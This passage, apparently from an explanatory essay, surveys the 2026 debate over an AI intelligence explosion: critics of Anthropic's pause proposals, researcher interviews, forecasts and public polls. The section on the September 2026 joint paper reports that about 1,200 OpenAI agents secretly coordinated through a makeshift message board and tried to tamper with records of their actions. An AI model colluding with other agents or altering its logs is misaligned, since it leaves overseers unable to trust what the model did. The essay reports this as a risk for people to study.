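Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but finds that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. He thinks Amodei's concern clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, the plan was a bid to have regulations written in their favour.

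Anthropic has since done some of what Sacks demanded. It postponed training its next model from November until at least January, and its staff fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh adds that more than 100 technical employees were moving to safety and security work, and that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. These steps put Anthropic at a real disadvantage when competitors are only months behind. But Amodei calls them experiments, so Anthropic can drop them when it likes, and a 14-day wait is much less than he recommends for everyone. Mowshowitz objects that even Anthropic's best safety practices are "woefully inadequate", and that its racing to stay ahead encourages others to race too.

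Karpf is especially sceptical of outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

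Suspicion of the companies is a reason to take the decision away from them, but it isn't evidence that a slowdown would be a mistake. Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf's objection, because they would require evaluators by law and let testers block a model. Congress hasn't passed such a law, so Anthropic can still decide for itself how long to wait.

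## What do researchers and the public expect, and why do they disagree?

Most AI researchers expect AI to take over much of their own work, but they disagree about whether progress would then keep speeding up. Outside forecasters expect the largest changes decades later than many people at AI companies do. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want it to stay under human control, though pollsters seldom ask which humans should control it.

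In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. About 29% thought this likely or quite likely, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey was conducted years before ChatGPT, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

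### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a fuller account of researchers' reasons, based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen feared that this automation would amplify every other danger, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or govern it.

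Seventeen also described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes on parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects alone. They disagreed about how hard the last step is. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed the question expected existing trends to continue until AI matched human researchers. Others thought AI would first need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or judgment. One PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform a field, which makes that skill very hard to evaluate.

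Sixteen of the 25 expressed scepticism about explosive growth at some point. Since 20 saw automated research as a severe and urgent risk, at least 11 must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because AI that only doubled the pace of research could still move faster than regulators could respond.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviewees suggested that people who expect automated research tend to leave universities for the companies, where they watch models beat expectations year after year. Companies also have an incentive to sound optimistic to investors. Academics face pressure to be skeptical, and one PhD student said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Either group could be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the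 evidence.

The 20 out of 25 should not be read as 80% of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. The team found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through contacts and recommendations. People who consider the subject silly were probably less likely to be invited or to accept.

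The interviewees disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is meant to catch. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check, but a system could exceed it without being dangerous. Another interviewee feared that limits would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. A former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see what the rule is.

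Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much of their AI research companies have automated, but only five clearly preferred it to red lines. Transparency matters more if companies don't release their best systems. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on release, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, four expected public release, and six expected a mixture or thought it would depend on the company.

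### The joint paper of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues on a possible intelligence explosion has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's neural networks. The group concludes that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They think the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

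Part of their evidence is that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They also give reasons for doubt. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028, so developers will need other kinds of training data. The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips.

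Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to increase risk in three ways. First, dangers could arrive before defences. For example, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Second, people could lose the expertise they need to oversee AI as they do less of the research. The OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 of them, were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Third, a state or company with far better AI than everyone else could escape the checks that now limit its power.

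They want governments to start by finding out what is happening inside the companies, through standard reports and possibly outside evaluators who test systems before internal use. They also want governments to consider limiting how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, and to prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Nearly all of the paper's many proposals are only things to "consider", and it leaves open whether and how governments should control decisions to train and use more capable AI. That may be why employees of rival companies could put their names to it alongside some of the industry's critics.

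### Forecasts of different milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

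These dates are conditional, so the 2050 date doesn't mean experts see a 50% chance of such AI by then. Combining the median answers gives a rough chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The definition is also demanding. The AI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be commercially available, so a system a company kept for its own research would not count. Company forecasts usually concern something narrower. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) concerns AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers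 than stop using AI to write code.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor without people | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |

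The three forecasts are compatible. AI might automate AI research in 2028 and still take decades to master every office job, though that delay would be surprising if an intelligence explosion followed.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel's dates may be too late. Its median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

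The panel was also too cautious about programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five of 15 problems, but forecasters who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction should probably predict earlier dates.

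### Company staff and everyone else

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's staff and the American public in *The AI expectations gap*. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of their work, gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026. Ninety-one percent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

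In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more people to be out of work, and the relationship was much the same. The groups differed mainly in how capable they expected AI to become and how much time they thought it would save. Experience may explain part of this difference. 26% of adults who use AI at work said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

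The Korean summary also reports that Anthropic's economic model gives median American growth in 2030 of 5.4% a year using the public's answers and 17.1% using the staff's. At 17.1%, the economy would double in about four and a half years, which would be extraordinary but still far slower than Hanson's next growth era.

Anthropic's staff know more than most people about what unreleased models can do. They also chose to work at a company that is trying to build very powerful AI, and they stand to gain if it succeeds. Their answers are useful evidence of what insiders believe, but 91% agreement in this self-selected group is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent experts would be.

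In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) separate how transformative AI could be from how much slow-moving people and organisations will hold back its effects. They take both seriously, but they think many company leaders take only AI's potential seriously and so expect a century of progress within a few years. Better benchmark scores would not settle this disagreement, because both sides already expect AI to become very capable.

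### Which disagreements concern facts, and which concern values?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, first released December 2025, revised September 2026) uses language models to analyze arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. It groups the speakers' causal explanations into 143 mechanisms: 70 about existential risk, 38 about jobs and 35 about human relationships. One common pessimistic mechanism is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people. A common optimistic one is that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed by people rather than produced by evolution.

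They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| What the speakers disagree about | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% |
| What is true now | 19% | 8% |
| What is desirable | 11% | 7% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems could counter bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that there is no second chance after an existential disaster. They also disagree about whether people's long history of finding countermeasures to new technology is relevant to a disaster that nobody could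 recover from.

Values seem to matter more in the debate about relationships, where they account for about a third of disagreements. Some speakers accept that an AI companion can make people less lonely but deny that this is real human connection. That group is too small to establish the difference statistically.

The method has limits. One host chose all the guests, and 76% of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the language models inferred. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the inferences seem reasonable. But the study can't reveal disagreements that the guests had no occasion to discuss.

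Values play a much larger part in disagreement about who should rule, or whether machines would be acceptable heirs, than in disagreement about whether AI could cause extinction. The public's values may also differ from the developers'. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans and concludes that they don't find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Evidence that such a future is achievable would not change the minds of people who don't want it.

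Forecasts and causal claims can at least be tested, though perhaps not before an intelligence explosion is under way.

### What the public wants, and who would be in control

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

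In a Quinnipiac poll, also from September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). This question doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, because someone could reasonably be very concerned whether they put the chance at 2% or 80%.

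Many Americans also doubt that people will keep the ability to think critically. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 55% of American adults were not confident that people would do so, while 15% were confident. Experts are more hopeful than the public about a related skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, 58% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the public.

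These forecasts don't cover who would be in charge. Two researchers could both expect automated AI research by 2028, while one expects a company's managers to direct it and the other expects nobody to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) comes closest to answering the question. The foreign policy experts surveyed disagreed about most of what the world would look like in 2035, but almost all thought that governments were failing to keep pace and that AI companies were already gaining power at their expense.

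About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Control by a company, a president or an international agency would all count as human control. Respondents showed little sign of wanting their present leaders to have that control, since 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.
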